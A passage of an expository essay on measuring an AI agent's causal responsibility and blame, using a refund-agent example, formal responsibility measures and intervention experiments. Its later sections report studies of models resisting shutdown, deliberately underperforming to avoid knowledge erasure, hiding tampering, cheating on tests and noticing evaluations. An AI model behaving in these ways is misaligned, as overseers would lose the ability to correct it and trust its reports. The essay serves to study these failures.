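| Stale record (R=1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Skipped check (K=0) | 1 | 1 |

In model A, the instruction becomes decisive once we correct the record, and the record becomes decisive once we remove the instruction. In model B, the instruction is decisive as long as we hold A_R, the variable for acting on the record, at its actual value. Holding it there doesn't count as a change, so k is 0.

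The scores in model A add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total. They are closer to a measure of how fragile the outcome was. Chockler and Halpern suggest using such scores to judge fault tolerance, since the failure of a component with a degree of 1 is enough to bring the system down. The warehouse check has a degree of 1 in both models.

The instruction's score in model B is open to question because it relies on an abnormal world in which the agent ignores the stale record. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem with Suzy, who scores 1 if we may imagine Billy throwing and missing, but 1/2 if we exclude that because Billy never misses. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use the 2015 definition of cause and divide 1 by the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed. The instruction scores 1/2 in model B as well by their formula. The record scores 1/2 in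 model A and 0 in model B under all three ways of counting, so its score is the better guide to how the models differ.

The choice of variables matters even more for degrees of responsibility than for causation, so scores are comparable only within one model. In the 11–0 election, the first voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2 if a single variable represents the other ten voters. In the refund case, suppose we split the order record into a status field and a delivery note, both stale and each enough on its own to produce a refund. The false instruction's score in model A then drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing about the shop or the agent has changed.

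Chockler and Halpern propose weighting variables by size. In their example, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They put each person's degree of responsibility at 1/2 without weights, and think the first person's should be higher. But the porch would have survived if either person had stayed away, so under Chockler and Halpern's own definition both degrees are 1, with or without weights. Weights would help if either load were enough to collapse the porch by itself, in which case the degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

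Degrees of responsibility also don't determine who should pay. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time and either rock would have broken it, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But American tort law often lets the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money, because a second wrongdoer doesn't reduce what the first one owes.

### Expected responsibility

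The degree of responsibility depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knew them at the time. An actor who is deciding what to do may be unsure both of the facts and of how the world works. Chockler and Halpern represent this uncertainty as an epistemic state, which is a list of the situations the actor considers possible before acting, with a probability for each. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over that list:

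blame = sum over situations s of Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

A firing squad of ten excellent marksmen illustrates the difference between degree of responsibility and degree of blame. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The gap is largest when the marksman with the live bullets is wrongly certain that his rifle holds blanks, since he can then have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0.

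For the skipped check, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the customer's claim to a refund being false. If the claim is true, a refund would be correct, so skipping the check cannot be responsible for a wrong one. If the claim is false, the check would stop the refund, and skipping it has a responsibility of 1. The degree of blame is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

If the agent should have given a probability of 0.9, perhaps because its instructions warned about this kind of fraud, the same calculation gives a degree of blame of 0.9. The degree of responsibility is 1 in both cases, since the claim was in fact false.

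Blame can also exceed responsibility. Suppose the customer who wrote the false instruction expects the agent to skip the check and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the order record is stale. In model A, the instruction has a responsibility of 1 if the record is correct and 1/2 if it is stale, so the customer's blame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. The record was in fact stale because of the shop's own mistake, so the instruction's actual responsibility is 1/2.

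### Whose knowledge counts

The formula works with any epistemic state, so someone has to choose one. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. Given what the doctor knew, the degree of blame is 0. But the danger is well documented, and a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is calculated from that better-informed state.

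*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the case of a driver who has had several beers and sincerely thinks an accident unlikely. Few people would excuse him because of that belief. The law recognises two standards, which *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts. Intention-based approaches require actual knowledge of the relevant facts, while negligence-based approaches require only that the consequence was reasonably foreseeable.

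Both standards are harder to apply to a trained agent. A language model may contain no number that corresponds to the 0.2, so an investigator would have to estimate it from the model's answers or behaviour. It is easier to establish what the agent should have believed, because the transcript shows which information it had and which tools it could have used. If nothing in the message, the record or the instructions gave reason to doubt the claim, a blame of 0.9 would be unfair to the agent, but might be fair to a developer who knew about the fraud and left it out of the instructions.

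The developer's blame also depends on whether we describe the outcome as one particular failure or as at least one failure among many requests. Suppose tests before launch showed that the agent skips the check in 5% of refund requests, and that 10% of those requests are unjustified and lead to a wrong refund. The developer's blame for launching without a compulsory check is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 for a wrong refund in one given conversation. If the requests are independent, the blame is over 0.99 for at least one wrong refund in the first thousand requests, because such a refund was almost certain and a compulsory check would have prevented it.

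A third possibility is to use what the actor knows after the event. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so before Glenn is ill, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Glenn then catches a cold. If spraying never prevents colds, there is a one-in-three chance that he would have stayed well without it, so Joe's degree of blame is now 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

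Legal theories have used all three epistemic states. An investigator working backwards from a failure naturally starts from the state after the event, which can be used to work out what probably happened. Using it to judge the agent's decision would be a mistake, because it includes evidence the agent didn't have, namely the failure itself.

### Several agents acting over time

Many systems divide work between agents, so that one plans, another carries out the plan and another checks the result. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies cause and responsibility in such teams. The decision process in the title is a standard model of several agents acting step by step in a shared environment that each can only partly observe. An agent's information state is whatever it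 bases its next action on. The paper turns the process into a structural causal model with an equation for every state, observation, information state and action at every step. Random influences become exogenous variables. If their values are known, it is possible to change one action and work out how the rest of the episode would have gone.

The usual definitions run into a problem when actions happen over time. In one of the paper's examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a diner's water and takes the second only if the water is not yet poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the diner dies. Without the first poisoning, he would have used his second chance and the diner would still have died, so the first poisoning alone fails the but-for test. The smallest set of actions that passes is the first poisoning together with doing nothing later, so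 the test wrongly counts doing nothing as part of the cause of death.

The 2015 definition avoids this result but gives a doubtful one in another example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in a diner's water or wine and chooses the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there too, the diner lives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

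Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that handles both stories. They start with a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. An action in the set is part of the cause only if, under those changes, the agent would still have been in the same information state when choosing it. Otherwise, it is a background condition. The assassin's inaction at his second chance is a background condition because he would have found the water unpoisoned. The bodyguard's choice is not in the set because changing the assassin's action is enough to save the diner.

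Persistence also causes a problem for the degree of responsibility. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only at the first chance has a degree of 1. If he would have tried again, his degree falls to 1/2, because we have to change two of his actions to save the diner. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own background actions out of the count, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. Software agents often retry failed steps, so without such a correction an agent could seem less responsible simply because it was more persistent. The new measure also takes a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, counting 0 for those in which the agent took no part. The older measure uses only the cause that gives the agent the highest score.

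The researchers tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which two pairs of players bid cards for prizes. They examined 250 games that one pair failed to win, with four to eight cards per player. In the six-card games, where the pair took 12 actions, the but-for test usually counted at least three actions as causes when they should have been background conditions, and the 2015 definition usually did so for at least two. Correcting these and related faults changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method. The researchers judged faults against principles they had proposed themselves, so the experiment shows how much the choice of definition matters but not which definition is right.

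One five-card game ended in a 0–0 draw, and 19 combinations of cause and background condition explained why the pair had not won. Most of the responsibility shifted from one player to the other as the researchers included more of this information in the calculation. So even an agreed definition of cause did not settle which player was more responsible. The method also required complete knowledge of the simple written rules the players followed and of every random event. It searched every possible alternative, which would be impractical for most language-model agents.

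Du and Chen apply degrees of responsibility to teams of language models. Their system keeps a tamper-evident log of messages between agents, finds actual causes, and reruns the episode to confirm each one. It then checks whether an agent broke a duty registered in advance. An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and was a cause of the outcome. If, in the refund case, another agent had the duty to keep order records current, that agent would be in breach under model B but not culpable for the refund, because the record did not contribute to it.

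Du and Chen tested their method on a team of agents that solved school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Some of the faults were planted. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so blaming only one agent would have been incomplete. The method's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. Without the test of duty, its error rose to 0.408. The comparison favours their method because they also used degrees of responsibility and registered duties to define the correct answers.

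Du and Chen also show why an agent can be responsible for a harm without being at fault. A malicious agent can decide to issue a harmful command if and only if it receives a message from an innocent agent. The message is then a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Under the test of duty, the innocent agent is not culpable, but the result depends heavily on what the duties are. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty without changing the causal facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

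### Training an agent to avoid blame

In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, Herlau applies these ideas before anything goes wrong, by training an agent not to cause harm. The agent is a camper who can set up a fire in a safe place for a reward of 10 or in an easier but unsafe place for a reward of 20. An unsafe fire burns down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100. A pyromaniac will burn the forest down in any case, so the total reward is −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping. An agent that only maximises reward therefore learns to camp unsafely.

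Herlau's method changes the reward. When the forest burns, the program uses the 2005 definition to find the actual causes, which may include the unsafe campfire and the pyromaniac. It then estimates how much sooner each cause occurred because of the agent's actions, compared with the longest delay the agent could have achieved. Each cause gets a blame factor between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the penalty for the fire multiplied by the largest factor. After training, the factor was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac. The agent camped safely and earned about −90 on the original scale, while an ordinarily trained agent earned −80.

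The demonstration is small, and a designer had to supply the causal model and specify how events in the simulation set its variables. Blame in this method differs from Chockler and Halpern's expected responsibility because it measures whether the agent hastened an event. Herlau calls this view of blame "quite rudimentary" and suggests adding intention.

Teaching an agent to avoid being a cause can also be dangerous. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes a bomb that explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin who controls the second switch thinks there is a 0.6 chance that another assassin will turn on the first. The chance of an explosion is therefore 0.6 if he leaves his switch off, and an explosion is certain if he turns it on. But because of how the detonators are wired, his choice causes the explosion with probability 0.6 if he leaves the switch off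 and only 0.4 if he turns it on. An agent that cared only about not being a cause would turn it on. Beckers concludes that making the harm less likely has to take priority over not causing it. Herlau's experiment does not include a case where these two aims conflict.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this kind of planning to groups. Each agent weighs its expected reward against the responsibility it may incur, and the method computes combinations of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy.

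### Intention and the cost of alternatives

Chockler and Halpern say that their measures leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement. Their example is President Truman, who was by any account partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he acted wrongly, one has to consider his alternatives and their consequences.

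Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness that compares the action taken, a, with each alternative a′. They first calculate how much more likely the action made the bad outcome:

δ = max(0, Pr(outcome if a) − Pr(outcome if a′))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the actor more:

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′)/N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest degree calculated for any alternative action. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, that cost can bring Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death close to 0.

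Suppose the refund agent should have assigned a probability of 0.9 to a wrong refund if it skipped the check and 0 if it ran the check, and that running the check costs 2 units more than skipping it. With N = 10, skipping the check has a blameworthiness of 0.9 × 8/10 = 0.72. With N = 100, it is 0.882. The theory does not fix N, so these numbers are most useful for comparing decisions with the same N. They do not depend on what happened afterwards. Skipping the check is equally blameworthy if the customer turns out to have been honest, so a developer can also apply the measure to near misses.

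Overdetermination also complicates blameworthiness. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a group of fishermen all overfish and the stocks collapse. Each fisherman justifiably expected the others to overfish, so his own restraint would probably have made no difference, and his blameworthiness is low. But if we treat the group as a single agent, its blameworthiness is close to 1. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) therefore defines blameworthiness for a group first and then divides it among the members using the Shapley value from game theory.

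Beckers considers two members of a firing squad who are each certain that the other will shoot. Neither raises the probability of the victim's death, so on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach neither is responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. He therefore adds that if two actions make the harm equally likely, an agent is also responsible for choosing the one more likely to be a cause of the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a man poisons someone whom he would otherwise have been persuaded to shoot. They accept a blameworthiness of 0 if the death was certain, but argue that in realistic cases it never is. Their reply works for people, but it may be weaker for software, where a second program can be almost certain to do what the first one did.

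Intention needs a separate definition. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea, saying that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

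An engineer can test a suspected motive by experiment. Suppose the engineer suspects that the refund agent skipped the check to close the conversation quickly. The engineer can make the conversation count as closed on time whether or not the agent checks, and tell the agent so. If the agent now does the check, closing quickly was the aim and the wrong refund was a side effect. If it still skips the check, the engineer should look for another explanation, such as a belief that the claim was genuine.

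The experiment's reliability depends on how well the agent adapts. Ward and colleagues give one definition in terms of an agent's own beliefs and preferences, and another in terms of its behaviour. They prove that the two agree if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it responds in the best way to every relevant change. But a trained agent might keep skipping the check out of habit after the reason for doing so is gone. The two definitions also cover only a single decision, while most agents make many in one episode.

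### Objections to blaming an AI system

Some researchers would reject this vocabulary. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". Ward and colleagues answer that a definition researchers can test on behaviour gives these words a precise meaning without assuming anything about a mind. This is a fair reply about intention, but it doesn't show that a system that intends something in this sense deserves blame for it.

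Philosophers usually say that responsibility also requires control over the action, and they disagree about whether such control requires free will. Beckers avoids this dispute by treating any action that results from the correct operation of an AI system's program as under the system's control, a test that a thermostat would also pass. He regards responsibility as weaker than blame and leaves blame for later work, since blame also depends on how bad the outcome was and what would have to be given up to avoid it.

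Psychologists draw similar distinctions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews theories in which people first judge whether someone caused an outcome, then whether that person could control it, and then whether there were mitigating circumstances. These can reduce blame even when the person remains responsible. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for ignorance but no other excuse. An agent that skipped the check because its operator had ordered it to save time would get the same degree of blame as one that skipped it for no reason.

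An investigator can use the numbers without settling any of this. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the degree of responsibility, and few would object to applying it to a stale record under that name. The degree of blame can likewise measure how strongly a given body of information pointed towards the failure. If the blame for skipping the check is 0.2 by the agent's own estimate and 0.9 by the evidence it had, the agent probably misjudged the evidence. If it is 0.9 by the agent's own estimate, the agent skipped the check while expecting a wrong refund, and the engineer should investigate what it was trying to achieve.

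## Changing what the agent observed

The calculations of cause and blame take the equations for the agent as given. An investigator can test those equations by editing something the agent observed, running the agent again and comparing its behaviour with what it did originally. The rival explanations must predict different behaviour after the edit.

In one variant of the refund case, the order record correctly reads "return requested" and the agent issues a refund anyway. One engineer thinks the agent misread the label, while another thinks it understood the label and was trying to close the conversation quickly. They could test this by changing the label to "item not yet received". If the agent misread the old label, wrong refunds should become rare. If it was trying to close the conversation quickly, they should continue at about the same rate.

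A careful version of the test has five steps:

1. State each explanation as a claim that an experiment could refute. For game-playing agents, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend naming the things in the scene that matter, what the agent has learned to recognise in them, and the behaviour that results.
2. Choose an edit and write down what each explanation predicts, including how large a change would count.
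3. Run the original and the edited version many times each, because two single runs can differ by chance.
4. Check that the edit changed what it was supposed to change, and as little else as possible.
5. Compare the results with the written predictions, then try a different edit aimed at the same factor.

People tend to skip writing down their predictions, but without them almost any result will fit either explanation. Suppose the new label cuts wrong refunds by a third. The first engineer can say that the label is still a little confusing, and the second can say that a clearer label also made refusing quicker. Both responses are harder to defend if each engineer has already committed to a number.

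An edit that would have prevented a failure may not explain it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes a program that searches for small changes to an agent's past actions that would have averted a failure such as a car crash. The program may report that the car could have slowed down or changed lanes. That is useful advice, but it doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the other car or saw it and took the risk.

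### Three kinds of edit

Atrey and colleagues wanted to test what people infer from saliency maps of agents that play Atari video games from images of the screen. A game stores its state, such as the position of the ball, in memory, and a drawing routine turns that state into pixels. The agent receives only the pixels. People explain its behaviour with concepts, such as "a gap in the wall of bricks". Atrey and colleagues classify edits by whether they alter the state, the pixels or the concepts.

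| Kind of edit | Pixels | Game state | Concept in question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changes | same | same | adding faint noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | changes | changes | same | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | changes | changes | changes | moving the player's character to a new position |

In the causal modelling literature, a "fat-hand" manipulation aims to change one thing but accidentally changes others, as when a thick finger presses two keys. Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on the hypothesis. Shifting all the bricks sideways preserves the gap, so it is a fair test of whether the agent recognises gaps, but a poor test of whether it recognises bricks near the edge of the screen.

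A semantics-preserving edit tests whether the agent's response stays the same. If the agent has learned to recognise gaps, it should respond to a shifted gap as it did to the original. To find out whether the agent needs the gap at all, the investigator has to remove the gap and nothing else, which is difficult.

Most pixel edits are distortions. If an investigator blurs the ball, the network receives a picture that the game could never have drawn, and its response may show only how it handles strange pictures. The game also continues with the ball where it was, so the next frame contradicts the edited one. Moving the ball in the game's memory and letting the game redraw the screen avoids both problems. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game state directly. They accept that careful pixel edits can sometimes produce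 the same images, and they warn that repeated edits would work badly on agents with a memory.

### Editing files, tools and instructions

Language-model agents have a kind of memory, because their input includes the transcript so far. The underlying state is the contents of files and databases, and tools turn that state into what the agent observes. If an investigator overwrites "returned" in a single tool result, the old status may remain in the order history, the confirmation email and the agent's own notes. It is safer to change the order in a copy of the database, restart the episode from before the agent first looked up the order, and let the tools produce their usual output.

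Instructions and messages have no underlying state to change, so the investigator has to edit the text itself. Adding a few typing errors to the customer's message is a distortion. Changing the customer's name and the item keeps the false refund rule in place. Deleting the whole message to remove the rule is fat-handed, because it also removes the request for a refund.

Aditya and Gerson give an example of editing a file to separate rival explanations. DeepSeek's model R1 came across a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making a test too easy because the test served a weapons project. When the researchers later asked whether anything had seemed suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. It might have objected to the weapons, or it might have wanted to stay consistent with its earlier copy. The researchers then changed the note to attribute the tampering to a human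 employee, but kept the reason for it. If R1 was objecting to the weapons, the rate of concealment should have changed little, but it fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models. Greater trust in its own notes looks like a weak explanation, because R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

Another of their cases shows why the fourth step matters. R1 took a maths test after reading a file that said any model scoring above 50% would have knowledge erased instead of being deployed. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Either it was protecting itself, or it thought the user wanted a low score. The researchers added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability, and R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs. R1's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) showed that it had noticed the sentence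 but treated the file as more important. An investigator who hadn't read this reasoning might have attributed the remaining low scores to self-preservation.

Two more thorough rewrites reduced the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to R1's ordinary rate of failure. The same researchers, Gerson and Aditya, conclude in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* that R1 did not care enough about the consequences to underperform. The edits can't support a much stronger conclusion. Both rewrites removed a remark about deployment and made the file longer. One also marked the passage on consequences as something for models to ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes. Labeling a threat as something to ignore might weaken a model's real concern about it as well as clear up a misunderstanding.

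### Moving the coin

An older experiment is the clearest example of the method. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it always lay at the far right, against a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, the agent reliably reached the coin.

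The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, and the agent often missed it. It may have been unable to cope with the new levels, or it may never have been pursuing the coin. In training, the coin was at the right-hand end, so agents seeking the coin and agents seeking that end would behave identically, and the training record fits both explanations. With the coin elsewhere, an incapable agent should die or get stuck, while a capable agent with a different goal should run past the coin to the end. The agent generally ran past it. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

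The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to move right. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time went through and kept moving right. The researchers also examined the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training. Across 950 images, a coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimate, and in a typical run through the permeable wall the estimate peaked just before the wall. So the critic had learned to value the wall while the agent's policy had learned to go right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

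An agent that always runs right will pick up some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would still hit it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later made a similar comparison in *CoinRun*. Their conventionally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's score alone therefore doesn't show that it was trying to get the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The researchers' proprietary algorithm reached 71.70% after a person chose between two candidate goals.

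Other experiments tested the structuring cause by changing the training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports fewer such failures in small grid worlds when training concentrated on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result.

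An agent that never pursues the coin may not perceive it, or may perceive it and ignore it. Moving the coin cannot distinguish these explanations, because the agent runs past it in both cases. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the failure is partly one of perception.

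The result of one such edit also may not apply to other agents. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so colour counted for more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports similar tests on 108 agents with different training histories, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair. In these mazes, shape usually counted for more than colour. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target. Still, giving each object a single score for each agent was enough to predict which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

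### The dispute over shutdown

The clarity of an instruction is easier to dispute than the position of a coin. In May 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models, while working through maths problems, prevented a shutdown of the computer they were running on. The newsletter Import AI (2025) gave the counts per 100 runs as 79 for OpenAI's o3, 30 for its codex-mini, 9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models might have been preserving themselves, or they might have been unsure what to do because they couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown.

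Google DeepMind's clarified prompt, which ended the resistance in Gemini, was one of five versions of the experiment. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction to comply takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
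| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. The 7% and Palisade's count of 9 resisting runs in 100 look inconsistent because the two groups measured different things. Palisade counted only successful prevention, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including a brief look around before complying.

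Palisade had meanwhile tested the same objection in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), using four increasingly explicit instructions. The last gave shutdown priority "over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's models still often resisted, and codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs with one explicit wording. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings in its setup and found them less effective than its own. Palisade published another round of results in October 2025, and TRT World (2025) reported that Grok 4 and o3 still resisted under clarified instructions.

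So o3 always complied with one group's clear instructions and sometimes defied the other's. Google DeepMind reads this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, which seems right. But the ambiguity explanation can't be tested if every remaining case of resistance counts as proof that the wording was still unclear. Testing it would require someone to judge whether the wording is clear before the runs. There is a little evidence that confusion doesn't fully explain the resistance. When Palisade asked models to repeat their instructions and report what they had done, some copied the instructions correctly and then reported doing the opposite. But a model can repeat an instruction correctly even when it's unclear which instruction takes priority.

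The groups also got different results when they warned models about the consequences of shutdown. Palisade told models that after a shutdown they would "never run again", and resistance rose substantially in every model tested. Google DeepMind's similar warning had no effect. These results are compatible because Google DeepMind added its warning only after making the priority explicit. Its experiment tests whether a drive to survive would override a clear instruction, while Palisade's tests whether the threat makes a difference when the instruction is less clear. A weak preference for survival that gives way to clear instructions would produce both results, and Google DeepMind says its findings don't rule one out.

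A commenter on Palisade's post proposed another explanation, that the models act as if they were still in training, with a hidden grader scoring the task. The commenter rewrote the prompt to describe a scored task in which the points came from allowing a shutdown once one was imminent. Resistance fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and 1 in 100 for codex-mini. Adding the "never run again" line raised it to no more than 2 in 100. The commenter had tuned the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result is the most convincing. That result favours the hidden-grader explanation over ambiguous instructions alone, since Palisade's explicit wordings should have worked as well if clarity was all that mattered. However, the commenter had also tidied up other confusing parts of the task.

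Some readers of Google DeepMind's post objected to the word "ambiguity" for a different reason. They argued that a model with almost any task to finish has a reason to avoid being shut down, which safety researchers have worried about for decades. An explicit instruction may outweigh that reason without removing it. Google DeepMind's transcripts fit this account. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it always cited the need to finish its task or save its progress.

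The objection is a good one, but it does not compete with Google DeepMind's explanation. "The priority was unclear" and "the shutdown got in the way of the task" both predict resistance in the original setting and none once the priority is clear or the task is finished. The results count against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, which should also have caused resistance after the last problem. One commenter suggested replacing the instructed task with a goal instilled by further training. Google DeepMind's side expected this to produce stronger resistance, so the experiment would not distinguish the two explanations either, though it would show how far the problem extends beyond prompts.

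### What else an edit can change

Google DeepMind's decisive edit stated the priority and also told the model to keep requesting problems, because some runs had stopped at that point, apparently trying to comply. The second instruction probably helped the model do what it was already trying to do, but the reported figures do not separate the effects of the two changes.

Changing what the agent observes can have a side effect that partly cancels the effect being tested. Aditya and Gerson gave the model Kimi K2 Thinking a number-guessing test, presented as a serious assessment, and it often cheated by looking up the answer. To see whether the stakes mattered, they rewrote the test as a casual game, and cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. The effect of the stakes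 may therefore have been larger than the 20-point drop.

A real cause can also have little visible effect when stronger causes are present. In the funding-email case, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced Kimi K2.5's disclosures only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons for disclosing, the same edit reduced them from 19% to 3%. Testing edits both singly and in combination guards against missing such a cause, but it requires many more runs.

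Another weakness of invented scenarios is that an agent may notice they are invented. Gerson and Aditya criticise their own guessing test for this reason, because no competent tester would leave the answer's location in the program the model was using. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini sometimes questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant runs with one. One of the researchers compared its position to that of an escape room player told that taking the key will end the game.

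Such suspicions do not always matter. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that finds its surroundings artificial from one that works out what the test measures, because only the second has the information it needs to adjust its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance at nearly the same rate whether or not it mentioned a test. This comparison sorts runs by what the model wrote, so it would miss an unwritten suspicion. Suspicion can also hide a behaviour instead of producing it. Schlatter and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found more self-preservation among models that described their situation as real. Investigators of the 2026 incidents involving Claude Mythos 5 could start from transcripts of real events instead of inventing a scenario, but an edited transcript can still look artificial where it was edited.

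## Replaying an episode when the agent acts by chance

Editing an observation and rerunning the agent shows what it tends to do after the change, but an investigation usually concerns one episode that has already happened. Suppose the refund agent is run many times on the same conversation and issues the wrong refund in 60% of runs with the false instruction and in 30% without it. The instruction clearly raises the risk, but the agent might have issued this particular refund even without it.

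Investigators can rerun the episode in two ways. Resampling reruns the policy repeatedly from a chosen point with fresh random draws, which gives a distribution of outcomes. A strict counterfactual keeps the original episode's random draws and changes only the event in question.

### Fresh draws or the original ones

In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) represent an episode as a structural causal model, in which fixed equations determine every state and action and all randomness comes from exogenous noise variables. To find out what a different action would have done, they infer which noise values could have produced the recorded episode, change the action, and rerun the equations with the inferred noise.

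In one example, Alice chose between two job offers a month ago and has since learned more about both companies. When she asks how the other job would have gone, she should use what she now knows about that company rather than imagine a typical one. The method can also keep the inferred noise for the environment while redrawing the agent's choices. For an agent that failed, this shows how it would usually have fared in the conditions of that episode.

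Buesing and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, averaging the counterfactual results over many recorded episodes gives the same result as resampling. The two methods' results therefore differ only for individual episodes.

Both answers can be useful. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a plant that dies in sunny weather. Their program checks whether more water would have saved it in that same weather, and then how often more water saves it across many simulated kinds of weather. The first result helps explain the death, and the second is better advice for next year.

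### What failure rates leave open

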